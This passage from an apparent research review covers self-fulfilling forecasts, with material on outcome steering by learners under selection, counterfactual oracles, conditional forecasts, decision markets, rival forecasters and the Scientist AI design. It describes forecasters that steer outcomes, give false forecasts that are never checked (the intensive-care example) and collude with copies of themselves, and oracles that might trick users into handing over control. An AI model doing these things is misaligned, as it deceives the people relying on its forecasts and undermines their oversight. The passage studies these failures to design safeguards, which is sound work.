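The second test used reinforcement learning in a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 points per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers set each learner to count only the current round's reward, so it should have defected.

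The learners defected without selection, but many learned to cooperate when selection was added, most often when the population was large and the intervals between selection steps were short. This happened even when selection followed every round and was based only on that round's reward. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation, and selection favors it.

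Q-learning could fail the second test even without selection. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time even though it was set to count only the current round. This persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. The learner seldom changed its action, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, and rewards were higher after cooperation. The failure depended on a starting point that the researchers had built in. Without it, the learner always ended up defecting.

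Krueger and colleagues then tried to break the link between a learner and the consequences of its actions. Their method, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so the next learner to arrive benefits from what the last one did. In both tests, this brought behavior close to that of ordinary training. But with ten learners and selection at every step, cooperation still reached 20 percent in some cases. In the Q-learning runs with swapping, no learner cooperated more than half the time.

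Their third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article a reader would click, and the site showed that article at the top. Seeing an article made readers of that type more interested in similar articles, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps.

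Selection made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests change faster and further, and sped up changes in the mix of readers. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader typically made up almost the whole audience. Among learners with the same accuracy, those under selection had changed their readers more when accuracy was above 60 percent and less when it was below, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit their influence.

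Context swapping did not help on the simulated news site. The researchers think this was because the copies of the site drifted apart, so a learner that had adapted to one audience faced a different one at the next step.

The three experiments show that changing the training procedure can bring out steering even when the measure of success stays the same. A developer who checked only the loss function would have missed the difference. The experiments don't show how much real readers respond to a recommender, because the influence was built into all three and the learners were tiny by today's standards.

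### Learned search and generalization

Hudson describes two further ways steering might arise without a gradient that rewards it. The first is search, in which a model might learn to consider several candidate forecasts, estimate the score of each and report the best. If its estimates accounted for how people would react to each forecast, it would choose a forecast as the knowledgeable forecaster does, even if its training had never compared forecasts on different outcomes.

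The second is generalization, or how a model behaves in situations its training didn't include. Suppose a model learns only from historical data and then makes public forecasts. Its training is consistent with rules such as "report what you expect to happen" and "report whatever will score best". These two rules give the same answer on historical data, because the past doesn't respond to forecasts. They differ only once the model's forecasts influence outcomes, which happens after training ends.

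Oesterheld and colleagues describe the more hopeful possibility. A model trained on historical data might take its forecast into account when forming beliefs about the world, but adjust the forecast only to match those beliefs, without considering the forecast's effect. The forecast and the beliefs can agree only at a fixed point. Hudson considers the possibility that the same training leads to steering. Neither prediction is based on an experiment with a model that was trained on historical data and then given real influence. The training loss is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

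### Language models trained to forecast

Since 2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train language models as forecasters. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the reward −(p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. This reward is the negative of the Brier score, which is equivalent to the quadratic score. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was trained on more than 110,000 events from the prediction market Polymarket that had already resolved.

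A model can't influence past events, so for a question about the past, R is flat, the steering term is zero, and an honest forecast earns the highest expected reward. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves a version of this for forecasting agents that look up evidence and update their forecasts over several dates. If the score is strictly proper and the agent sees no evidence from after the date of its forecast, an agent that maximizes the training reward also gives the best forecasts. That result is about resolved questions and doesn't carry over to published forecasts that can change the answer.

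Training on resolved questions also gives the forecaster a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) recommends this property for safe AI systems in general.

Extreme forecasts are poor evidence that a forecaster is steering outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on outcomes improved Brier scores by 5 to 10 percent, but warns that long training can push forecasts toward 0 or 100 percent. A forecaster that steers outcomes would often make similar forecasts. The outcomes here were already fixed, however, so steering cannot be the cause. The paper suggests that such a model may have stopped searching and reasoning properly.

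The choice of score can matter even when forecasts don't influence outcomes. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper scores as rewards for the same model, with the same questions from resolved news stories and the same amount of training. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the best calibration. In theory, all five scores reward the same honest report, so the differences must come from what the models learned in limited training. This gives some support to the worry about uneven stakes, although the exponential score was not among the five.

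Resolved questions have drawbacks that lead researchers to use unresolved ones instead. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, point out that the answers may already be in the model's training text. They also warn that rewarding a model for a single known outcome can teach it to rationalize that outcome. A model can't have seen the answer to a question about the future, but its forecast could affect what that answer turns out to be.

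Han and colleagues trained three small open models on such questions. Each evening, the models searched the web and forecast events due the next day. The system stored the forecasts, collected the answers about 24 hours later and used the Brier score as the reward. Over eight days of training, the models generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

The researchers did not test for steering, and their setup gave the models little opportunity for it. One sample question was about the next day's highest temperature in Dallas, which no forecast could change. Another was about the next day's price of hogs, which a forecast might move if traders read and believed it, but these forecasts stayed in storage until the answers were known.

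Researchers have observed steering in small simulated learners, and better forecasting in language models that had little or no influence on the outcomes they forecast. Theory predicts that a language model would also steer if its training included the effects of its own published forecasts.

Even when forecasts are published, whether training rewards steering depends on how the trainer compares them. In the training by Han and colleagues, each model makes four forecasts for every question, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. All four are scored against the same outcome, so if publishing one of them made the event more predictable, all four scores would tend to rise together, and most of the gain from steering would cancel out. Steering would be rewarded again if a developer released several versions of the model, let each publish its own forecasts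 to its own users, and kept the version with the best record.

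## Counterfactual questions, conditional forecasts and rival forecasters: removing the influence

Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, under any strictly proper score, a forecaster that knows how people will react and looks for the highest-scoring report can have a reason to steer the outcome. To remove that reason, a designer has to change the question or the score. The designer can ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast, ask for a separate forecast for each possible response, or make forecasters compete.

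### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions or makes predictions. As a worst case, they assumed that the oracle is far more intelligent than its users and could write an answer that tricks them into giving it control.

After the oracle has answered, a random draw decides whether to erase the answer. In most cases there is no erasure. The oracle then gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper score. If F is the quantity in question and o is the answer, then

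reward = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise.

The oracle is rewarded only for being right when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by tricking readers. When the answer goes unread, F cannot depend on o. The response function is therefore flat, and the oracle's best answer is the average value of F given an erasure. This argument fails if the oracle can tamper with the automatic system.

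Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If no forecast is published, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to zero. If a forecast is published, a company earns 0.7 times what it would have earned without one, plus 0.6 times the forecast. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased, but not when they were published. For example, a company that would have earned 6 gets a forecast of 6 and then earns 7.8. The self-fulfilling forecast would be 10.5.

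The oracle learns only from erased answers. If it erases 1 percent of its answers, it needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. A higher rate would speed up training, but users would lose more answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking several questions at once, so that one erasure provides several scores. Han and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping all their models' forecasts in storage, which treated each one as an erasure.

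The method also depends on what users do after an erasure. If they ask a second oracle the same question, they will react to its answer, and the first oracle may learn to predict that reaction. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment even though nobody has seen the forecast. Otherwise the automatic system has no outcome to score the forecast against.

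Oracles run by other people can cause the same problem. Suppose two newspapers forecast runs on the same bank, and each erases some of its own forecasts at random. When one newspaper's forecast is erased, depositors usually still see the other's. Each oracle therefore learns to predict how depositors react to the other's forecast, so p₁ = R(p₂) and p₂ = R(p₁). For the bank with fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent, these equations hold only if both newspapers announce the same fixed point, so their forecasts would be self-fulfilling despite the erasures. The newspapers could prevent this by using the same random draw for their erasures.

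*Underspecification of Oracle AI* says that a counterfactual oracle's safety depends partly on such interactions and on the exact counterfactual its designers choose. Erasing an answer is not quite the same as having no oracle. For example, if a newspaper that normally prints a forecast leaves the space blank, its readers may be alarmed, and the oracle will learn to predict their reaction too.

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, argues that the erasure design also works for a system that only predicts what comes next and has no reward to maximize. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasures into the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, so users never lose an answer. But without real erasures, nobody can check whether the oracle is right about that imagined world.

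### When the unread answer is the wrong one

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) objects that the counterfactual question assumes nobody reads the answer, which any reader of the answer knows is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer "describes the wrong world".

How much this matters depends on the question. It makes no difference for tomorrow's temperature and little difference to an investor who only wants to know which of the 26 companies will earn the most. If the oracle forecasts all of them, publication multiplies every profit by 1.3, so their order stays the same.

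The counterfactual question has an advantage here. Suppose an ordinary oracle names a single company as the future leader, and being named raises that company's profit by 30 percent. Any of the top six companies would then come first if the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking an oracle such a question when people will always read the answer, because the answer would determine the outcome.

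The reader of a warning wants to know what would happen if nobody read it. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out, people who ask about future risks hope that the predictions will prove false because somebody acted on them. A forecast that a river will flood a town if nobody raises the banks is useful even if the town then raises them.

Heitzig's objection is strongest when the reader has to prepare for what will really happen. Suppose a hospital is using a published epidemic forecast to decide how many beds to staff. The counterfactual answer may be that infections would soar, but the government reads it too and orders people to keep their distance, so the beds stay empty. The answer also doesn't help the government choose among measures, because it covers only what would happen without the forecast. Heitzig would ask about the world in which people read the answer, and have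 the oracle report a set of probabilities.

### One forecast for each response

Another solution is to ask what will happen under each response people might make. The United Nations' climate panel does this when it projects global temperatures for several levels of emissions.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of an epidemic in which the government orders social distancing if the announced chance of a large outbreak is above one half. The outbreak happens exactly when there is no distancing, so no single forecast can be correct, as with the event that flipped at one half.

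Now suppose the forecaster announces two probabilities of an outbreak, 100 percent without distancing and 0 percent with it, and the government chooses the option with the lower probability. It orders distancing, and there is no outbreak. Both forecasts are correct, although nobody will see the outbreak that would have happened without distancing.

This works because the forecast affects infections only through the government's choice. Boeken and colleagues call the outcome forecast-invariant if

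P(outcome | response, forecast) = P(outcome | response)

for every forecast. Each response then has its own response function, and each of these functions is flat.

Forecast invariance is also provably necessary in one sense. If we know which things can influence which, but not how strongly, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist only if the response cuts every connection between the forecast and the outcome.

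The condition can fail in two ways. First, people might stay at home because the forecast frightened them, whatever the government ordered. The forecaster would then have to count their behavior as part of the response and give a forecast for each combination of government order and public behavior. Second, the government might have private information, for instance about a dangerous new variant. If it ordered people to keep apart after a mild forecast, that would suggest it knew something the forecaster did not. An outbreak would then be more likely than if the same order had followed an alarming forecast.

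If the condition holds, the probabilities for each response do not change when the forecast changes, so a forecaster with a good enough class of models learns them in one round and needs little retraining. But she learns them only for responses that occur in her data.

### The forecast that nobody can check

Conditional forecasts create a new incentive to mislead. Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the chance is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is exactly 70 percent. The patients then get no extra care, and 90 percent of them die.

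Suppose the unit asks for the probability of death with and without extra care, and chooses the option with the lower forecast. If the forecaster honestly reports 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it, the patients get the care and her expected squared error is 0.16. If she falsely reports 95 percent with extra care, the unit withholds it. Then 90 percent of patients die, as she forecast for that case, and her expected squared error is 0.09. Her false forecast is never compared with an outcome, because no patient gets the extra care.

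Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. They proved that if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make honest reporting the forecaster's best strategy in every case.

Boeken and colleagues proved more broadly that if the decision maker can react to forecasts in any way, even the forecast that is scored may be false. Suppose that an event has a 50 percent chance after one action and a 10 percent chance after another, and that the decision maker takes the second, more predictable action only when the forecast for it is wrong. A forecaster who reports 20 percent for that action has an expected squared error of 0.10, while an honest forecaster's is 0.25. Few decision makers would react this way, but the example shows that no ordinary proper score works for every reaction.

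They offer two remedies. The decision maker can pay the forecaster according to how good the outcome is, as Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2020, and add a small payment for accuracy. If the forecaster in the intensive care unit earns one point for each survivor plus 0.5 × (1 − squared error), she expects 1.22 points per patient for honest forecasts and 0.56 for the lie. The payment for accuracy has to be too small to outweigh the difference in outcomes between the best action and the next best, so the decision maker needs some idea of that difference beforehand.

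This remedy gives the forecaster a stake in the patients' survival, which is easy to count. Hudson objects that for many decisions, people cannot specify what they want that precisely. The outcome might also change what they want, or impair their ability to report it.

The other remedy is to score only the squared gap between the forecast and the actual frequency, leaving out the variance that steering lowers. The decision maker can estimate the gap alone from several cases with the same forecast. If f is the forecast, n is the number of cases, and p̂ is the share in which the event happened, the estimate is

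(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term removes the part of the first term that is due to chance. On average, the result exactly equals the squared gap, even with only two cases, but it can't be used for an event that happens only once.

This score no longer rewards the lie about extra care, but it doesn't punish it either, because the honest forecaster and the liar both have a gap of zero for the option the unit chooses. With the lying forecaster, 90 percent of the patients still die.

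### Deciding at random

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues found a way to punish such lies in decision markets. In these markets, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, traders forecast the results of each possible action, the decision maker chooses an action, and trades about the other actions become void.

In their example, a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60 percent chance and developer B an 80 percent chance. A trader agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70 percent. If she only raises A's forecast to 70 percent, the manager still hires B, and she earns nothing for her information. If she also pushes B's forecast below 70 percent, the manager hires A, and she profits from her correction to A's forecast.

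Their solution is for the manager to choose at random, with every action having some chance, and to divide each score by the probability of the action taken. If the manager takes action a with probability d(a), a trader's expected score is

the sum over actions of d(a) × [1/d(a)] × (expected score for a).

The probabilities cancel, so changing the manager's choice gains her nothing. She does best to be honest about every action.

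Suppose the intensive care unit chooses the better-looking option for 95 percent of patients and the other for 5 percent. Scores for patients given the rarer option are then multiplied by 20. If a forecaster falsely reports that 95 percent of patients would die with extra care, a few patients still receive it, and their outcomes show that her forecast was false. Her total expected error for the two options is 0.81, compared with 0.25 if she is honest.

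But after honest forecasts, the unit has to withhold effective care from 5 percent of its patients, so 3.5 more patients in every hundred die. It could withhold care from only 0.1 percent, but each score for that option would then be multiplied by a thousand. Chen and colleagues proved that strictly rewarding honesty about every action requires some chance of taking each one, and that the most the decision maker might have to pay grows without limit as any of these chances approaches zero. Hudson adds that a model trained this way would need enormous amounts of data to learn from such rare cases, and that people may be unable to commit to an action that looks terrible.

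The proof also assumes that traders care only about their average payoff and consider one trade at a time. A trader who expects to trade again might still mislead others first and profit from their mistakes later. Chen and colleagues' design pays traders by scoring their forecasts. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) presents a version in which traders buy and sell securities instead, with the same expected payoff.

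### Forecasters who compete

Hudson's joint scoring rules need no random choice. Two models each forecast the result of every action, and each one's score is its own proper score minus the other's. With more than two models, each one's score is its own proper score minus the average of the others', and in both cases the scores add up to zero.

Let q be the true probability of the event after the chosen action, and let a and b be the two forecasts for that action. Under squared error, model A's expected score is

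(b − q)² − (a − q)².

The variance q(1 − q) appears in both models' errors and cancels. An action with more predictable results lowers both errors equally, so neither model gains from bringing it about. Boeken and colleagues had to estimate the variance from repeated cases to remove it, but here subtracting the rival's error removes it, even for an event that happens once.

The decision maker must also believe the more optimistic forecast for each action and then take the action that looks best. Suppose both models report 95 percent deaths with extra care and 90 percent without. The unit withholds the care, and both score zero. But if model B reports the true figure for extra care, 20 percent, the unit believes it and provides the care, and B scores 0.56 at A's expense. The shared lie is therefore not an equilibrium. A model also gains nothing by making a bad action look good, because the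 unit then takes that action and the false forecast is scored against the outcome.

Hudson's theorem assumes that all the models know the true probabilities for every action, that each maximizes its own expected score given the others' reports, and that the decision maker can always say which of two results is better. Under these assumptions, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, and all the models forecast that action's results honestly. Hudson also proved that among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only scores of this type have these properties, so a developer is unlikely to produce such incentives by accident.

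The theorem doesn't guarantee honest forecasts for actions the decision maker rejects, but rivals limit how far those forecasts can be from the truth. Suppose one treatment leads to death in 20 percent of cases and another in 25 percent. If model A reports 35 percent for the worse treatment, model B can report just under 20 percent for it. The unit then chooses that treatment, and B wins because its forecast is closer to the truth. In equilibrium, forecasts for the worse treatment have to lie between 20 and 30 percent. The limits are looser for actions that are much worse than the best one.

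A decision maker who wants strictly honest forecasts for more actions can choose at random among the actions that seem acceptable. Unlike in the markets of Chen and colleagues, the decision maker does not have to risk taking the others.

The decision maker can find it hard to believe the optimist when the forecasts conflict. With two models, she can use the average forecast instead if her preferences satisfy the independence axiom, a standard condition in choice theory. With three or more, a single honest model may not outweigh the others, and the guarantee can fail.

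The actions also have to be specific. If someone asks how much she would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants, the models can still influence which dish she orders. Hudson shows that she can search a long list of detailed options by repeatedly asking which half contains the better choice, so a list of 1,024 options takes ten comparisons.

### A test in a small simulation

Hudson tested the idea in the simulation with eight actions, where training without competition had led to steering. Eight variables described the circumstances, and a random neural network set the true probabilities. One version of the competition paired a model with a frozen copy of itself. Another used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model.

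In both versions, forecasts became more accurate for the chosen action and across all eight actions, and the decision maker's results kept improving. A model without competition was still the most accurate about the chosen action.

Hudson then tried to cure models that already steered. Competition with a frozen copy worked about as well as removing the steering term from the gradient. The formula for the expected score explains why. If D(x) is the probability that the decision maker takes action x, model A's expected score is

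the sum over actions of D(x) × (A's expected score for x − B's expected score for x).

Steering means changing D(x). When the two models make identical forecasts, the difference in parentheses is zero for every action, so changing D(x) has no effect. The dropout version reduced steering faster and further than the other two versions. Hudson suspects this was because the decision maker tried a wider range of actions.

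The results changed little when Hudson used the average forecast, squared error instead of the logarithmic score, more than two forecasts, or models that had first trained on historical data. But in all the main comparisons the competing forecasts came from a single network, so the rivals had nearly the same knowledge. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about rivals whose knowledge differs.

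### Unequal knowledge and collusion

If one model has more information about some actions than its rival, the difference in parentheses is no longer the same for every action, and a model can again improve its expected score by steering the decision. Suppose model B has no information about the intensive care patients and reports 50 percent for both options. Its expected squared error is 0.25 whatever the unit does, so subtracting it doesn't change which action gives A the best expected score.

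If A is honest, the unit provides the extra care and A's expected score is 0.09. If A reports that 60 percent die with extra care, the most optimistic forecast for each option is 50 percent, so the unit sees no benefit from the extra care and saves the expense. A then scores 0.16, and 90 percent of the patients die. Hudson leaves open whether a joint score could guarantee honesty when forecasters have different information.

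Using two copies of the same model would give both forecasters the same knowledge, but it would also make collusion easier. Because the scores add up to zero, the two can never both gain from false forecasts, but they can report the same false forecast and each score zero, as they would if both were honest. Normally, either one could then gain by switching to an honest forecast. But a model that expects its copy to match whatever it reports will expect to score zero either way, so the score gives it no incentive to be honest. This did not arise in the simulation, because each training step held the rival's forecast fixed.

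Competition also creates a danger that an ordinary score doesn't. A model that could affect the world other than through its forecasts would gain by making its rival's forecasts wrong.

### What the person asking has to provide

All of these designs shift some of the work to the person who asks.

| Design | What the person has to do | What the person learns |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Leave some answers unread and score them automatically | What would happen if the answer never arrived |
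| Conditional forecasts with a random decision | List the possible actions and risk taking any of them | What would follow from every action |
| Conditional forecasts with payment by results | List the actions and put a number on how good each outcome is | The best action and what would follow from it |
| Rival forecasters | List the actions and find forecasters with equal knowledge who do not collude | The best action and what would follow from it |

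An intensive care unit that can list its treatments and count its survivors could reasonably reward a forecaster by results. A government choosing among policies might find it easier to say which of two forecasts it prefers than to put a number on every outcome, which is a reason to use rival forecasters. If people only want a warning and can accept losing some of the answers, the counterfactual oracle requires the least of them, because they don't have to list any actions.

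The newspaper that forecasts bank runs fits none of these cases well. Its readers want to know what will happen after they have read the forecast, and the counterfactual answer doesn't tell them that. A forecast conditional on the depositors' response would be uninformative, because all of them withdrawing their money is itself the run.

The newspaper could still use competition for a single forecast. Suppose it publishes model A's forecast, p, and model B then makes a secret forecast after seeing it. B's best forecast is R(p), so A's expected score is −(p − R(p))². A can no longer gain from a false forecast. But A's score is zero at 10, 60 and 90 percent, so the competition doesn't favor 10 percent, where the bank stays calm, over 90 percent, where a run is likely.

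## Scientist AI and set-valued answers: removing the choice

Competition could rule out false forecasts of a bank run, but not determine which self-fulfilling forecast the newspaper announced. Two proposals from 2026 let the forecast influence readers but take the choice of forecast away from the predictor. In the Scientist AI design, separate code chooses among the forecasts that would come true, using criteria people have written down. In Heitzig's design, a fixed rule determines the set of probabilities the system reports, to "take away the choice rather than the influence".

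### The Predictor and the Scaffold

Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as an alternative to AI agents. It would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. They recognized that self-fulfilling forecasts would still be a danger, because the system could be free to choose which forecast came true. They recommended asking it counterfactual questions and having a second copy check whether revealing an answer would do harm. For example, the system would withhold a forecast that might sway an election.

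They also saw a weakness in counterfactual questions. If the system's data rule out the imagined situation, the probability of anything in that situation is zero divided by zero. Any answer would then fit the training objective, so the system would again be free to choose its answer.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into two parts. The Predictor, written Q, takes a statement y and background information x, and returns Q(y | x), the probability that y is true given x. The Scaffold is code that queries the Predictor and decides what to release to users.

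The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its prior probabilities and those data. Before training, a step called contextualization labels each record either as a fact, such as a measurement, or as something that somebody said. If a newspaper wrote that a bank was insolvent, the data record only that the newspaper wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it was true. This is meant to keep the Predictor from imitating the people who wrote its data, including their goals.

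*The Case for Scientist AI*, by the system's developer LawZero, illustrates the problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict how the team will do in the World Cup. He can predict a loss and then throw the game. The Predictor has no such reason to influence events, because its training only rewards probabilities that fit data collected beforehand.

### The fixed-point condition at deployment

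The Predictor still has to forecast the effects of released answers. It treats a released answer as an intervention, a value set from outside and written do(answer = q), rather than as evidence. If newspapers have mostly predicted runs at weak banks, a high forecast is evidence that a bank is weak. But when the Scaffold sets the forecast to 90 percent, it changes only what depositors do later, not the quality of the bank's loans. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that an intervention change the Predictor's probabilities for future events but not for past ones.

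The Scaffold can now query the Predictor for the probability of a run if the Scaffold released a forecast of 10, 50 or 90 percent. If the Predictor has learned the bank's response function correctly, it returns 10, 47.6 and 90 percent. Each query has only one correct answer, so the Predictor doesn't choose between forecasts.

The choice arises only when the Scaffold releases a number. Bengio and colleagues ask that the number q satisfy

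q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

This is the condition R(q) = q, with the Predictor's estimate of R(q) on the right side in place of R(q) itself. In Muth's theory, people's expectations satisfy the condition. A lender that retrains may reach it after many rounds. Here the Predictor's training doesn't involve the condition, and the Scaffold applies it just before releasing an answer. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, it excludes the false forecast of 100 percent that the quadratic score rewarded, but 10, 60 and 90 percent all satisfy it.

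All this depends on the Predictor's estimates for forecasts that nobody has released. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe making such estimates accurate as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers create small artificial situations in which a forecast affects the outcome, and add the results to the training data. They also assume that future events follow the same causal laws as past ones. It is uncertain whether depositors would react to a real newspaper as people did in an artificial test.

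### Choosing by audited criteria

When several forecasts satisfy the condition, the Scaffold has to choose among them by explicit, audited criteria. Bengio and colleagues would allow it to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm, using a definition of harm that the designers set beforehand. If the designers count a bank run as harm, the Scaffold announces 10 percent.

Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested four months earlier that the choice could ignore consequences, for example by picking the least committal forecast about the future. If that means the forecast closest to 50 percent, the newspaper would announce 60 percent and cause a run more often than not. This is a good reason to let the Scaffold consider consequences, but then somebody has to decide which consequences are bad, which is easy for a bank run and hard for an election. If a candidate would win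 45 percent of the vote after a forecast of 45 and 55 percent after a forecast of 55, any rule that picks the less harmful result favors one side.

The Scaffold also has a guardrail that can block a forecast. The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of the harm if the Scaffold releases the forecast and if it releases nothing. It blocks the forecast if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a threshold α or more. Suppose α is 2 and a run has a 40 percent chance if the newspaper publishes nothing. A forecast of 90 percent would raise the log-odds by 2.6, so the guardrail blocks it. If the chance without a forecast is already 70 percent, the same forecast raises the log-odds by only 1.35, so the guardrail allows it.

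This comparison assumes saying nothing is the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. The 70 percent case is one of them, because announcing 10 percent would make a run much less likely than silence would.

Sometimes no forecast satisfies the condition, and the Scaffold may then release one that comes as close as possible. In the school example, 78 percent of students graduate if the announced chance is 75 percent or less, and 73 percent if it is higher. The gap between forecast and outcome is 3 points if the Scaffold announces 75 percent, but just over 2 points if it announces slightly more. A Scaffold that minimized the gap would therefore announce slightly more than 75 percent. Although this criterion concerns only accuracy, using it would lower the graduation rate by 5 points, because no student would get extra help.

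The people who write the criteria therefore make a real decision, and they may have interests of their own. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that firms whose predictions strongly influence people can steer them toward more profitable outcomes. A newspaper that sells more copies during a panic could write a rule that favors 90 percent. An auditor would not detect this by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but would see it by reading the rule. Bengio and colleagues don't specify who the auditor should be, and their safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse. A written rule is easier to challenge than a preference hidden in a neural network if someone outside the newspaper is allowed to read it.

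### What consequence-invariant training guarantees

The division of labor works only if the Predictor has no preferences that bias its estimates. Bengio and colleagues rely on consequence-invariant training, in which nothing may reward, penalize or select a Predictor because of what its released answers cause. Developers therefore may not use reinforcement learning on published forecasts, or choose between saved versions of the Predictor by how accurate each was after release. Selection of this kind produced steering in simulations by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike.

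The Predictor can still learn about consequences, because training may penalize it for forecasting them wrongly. Outcomes that follow a released answer can also enter the data for a later training run. This amounts to retraining, which doesn't in itself reward steering. But choosing between designs by their record after release would reward steering, even if every training run obeyed the rule.

Suppose we relabel the possible futures without changing the past or the starting beliefs. Formally, training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabeled counterpart alike, so it never favors one future over another that was equally likely at the start.

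Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. If the announced probability of a step to the right is between 25 and 75 percent, it becomes the actual probability, so every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. A forecaster who wanted to keep the marker near +10 could announce 75 percent whenever it was to the left of +10 and 25 percent whenever it was to the right, and her forecasts would be perfectly calibrated.

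Left and right are interchangeable in this example, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must give a step to the right from +5 the same probability as a step to the left from −5. The forecaster who is aiming for +10 violates this rule, because she gives the first step 75 percent and the second 25 percent. But a forecaster who always pushes the marker back toward zero obeys it, because zero is its own mirror image. The rule therefore prevents some kinds of steering and allows others, and how much it prevents depends on how many such symmetries the world has. Bengio and colleagues do not analyze this.

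Their main theorem concerns Predictors that are dangerous, meaning that they would raise the log-odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit even with the guardrail in place. At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × S.

S is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialized Predictors are grouped by their loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share of dangerous Predictors.

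They argue that S is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. Suppose a Predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each. If 1 percent of Predictors with a given loss make each of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, since real errors need not be independent.

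The proof of the theorem is short. Showing that C and S are small is harder, and nobody can compute either one directly. Consequence-invariant training gives a reason to expect a small C, because no training signal favors dangerous Predictors, but dangerousness might happen to correlate with something that training does reward. The paper reports no experiments, and it lists what contextualization must do without giving a finished algorithm for it.

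Even if both numbers are small, the theorem doesn't determine which self-fulfilling forecast to release. The argument from coordinated errors doesn't apply, because announcing 90 percent instead of 10 involves only one forecast, and either one would be correct. The design depends on the criteria the Scaffold uses to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues also leave open what happens when several Predictors interact, such as when two newspapers forecast runs on the same bank.

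### Answering with a set

Heitzig objects to letting a system pick one of several self-fulfilling answers, because a capable system could learn to exploit whatever selection rule it used. He would have the oracle report a set of probabilities instead. Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the oracle reports the set C. If C contains a single forecast p, f(C) is R(p). If C is empty, the oracle has given no answer, and f(∅) is the baseline probability of the event.

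The simplest requirement would be that f(C) belong to C. At the newspaper's bank, the set containing only 10 percent meets this requirement, and so does the set containing only 90 percent. These sets have no member in common, so no single smallest set meets the requirement, and the oracle would still have to choose. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 100 percent also meets it but is useless as an answer.

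Heitzig's stricter requirement starts from what readers may do with a set. Someone who hears "10 to 40 percent" might settle on 25 percent and act on that, and the report should still be right. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

In words, C contains exactly the probabilities that would result if readers adopted some subset of the answer. The empty set is a subset of every set, so C must also contain the baseline, which is the probability when the oracle gives no answer. If a run has a 40 percent baseline chance, the set containing only 10 percent now fails.

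There is always a smallest strongly self-consistent set, contained in all the others. If F(C) denotes the right side of the equation, then enlarging C never removes members from F(C), because every subset of the old C is also a subset of the new one. The Knaster–Tarski theorem implies that any such F has a smallest fixed point.

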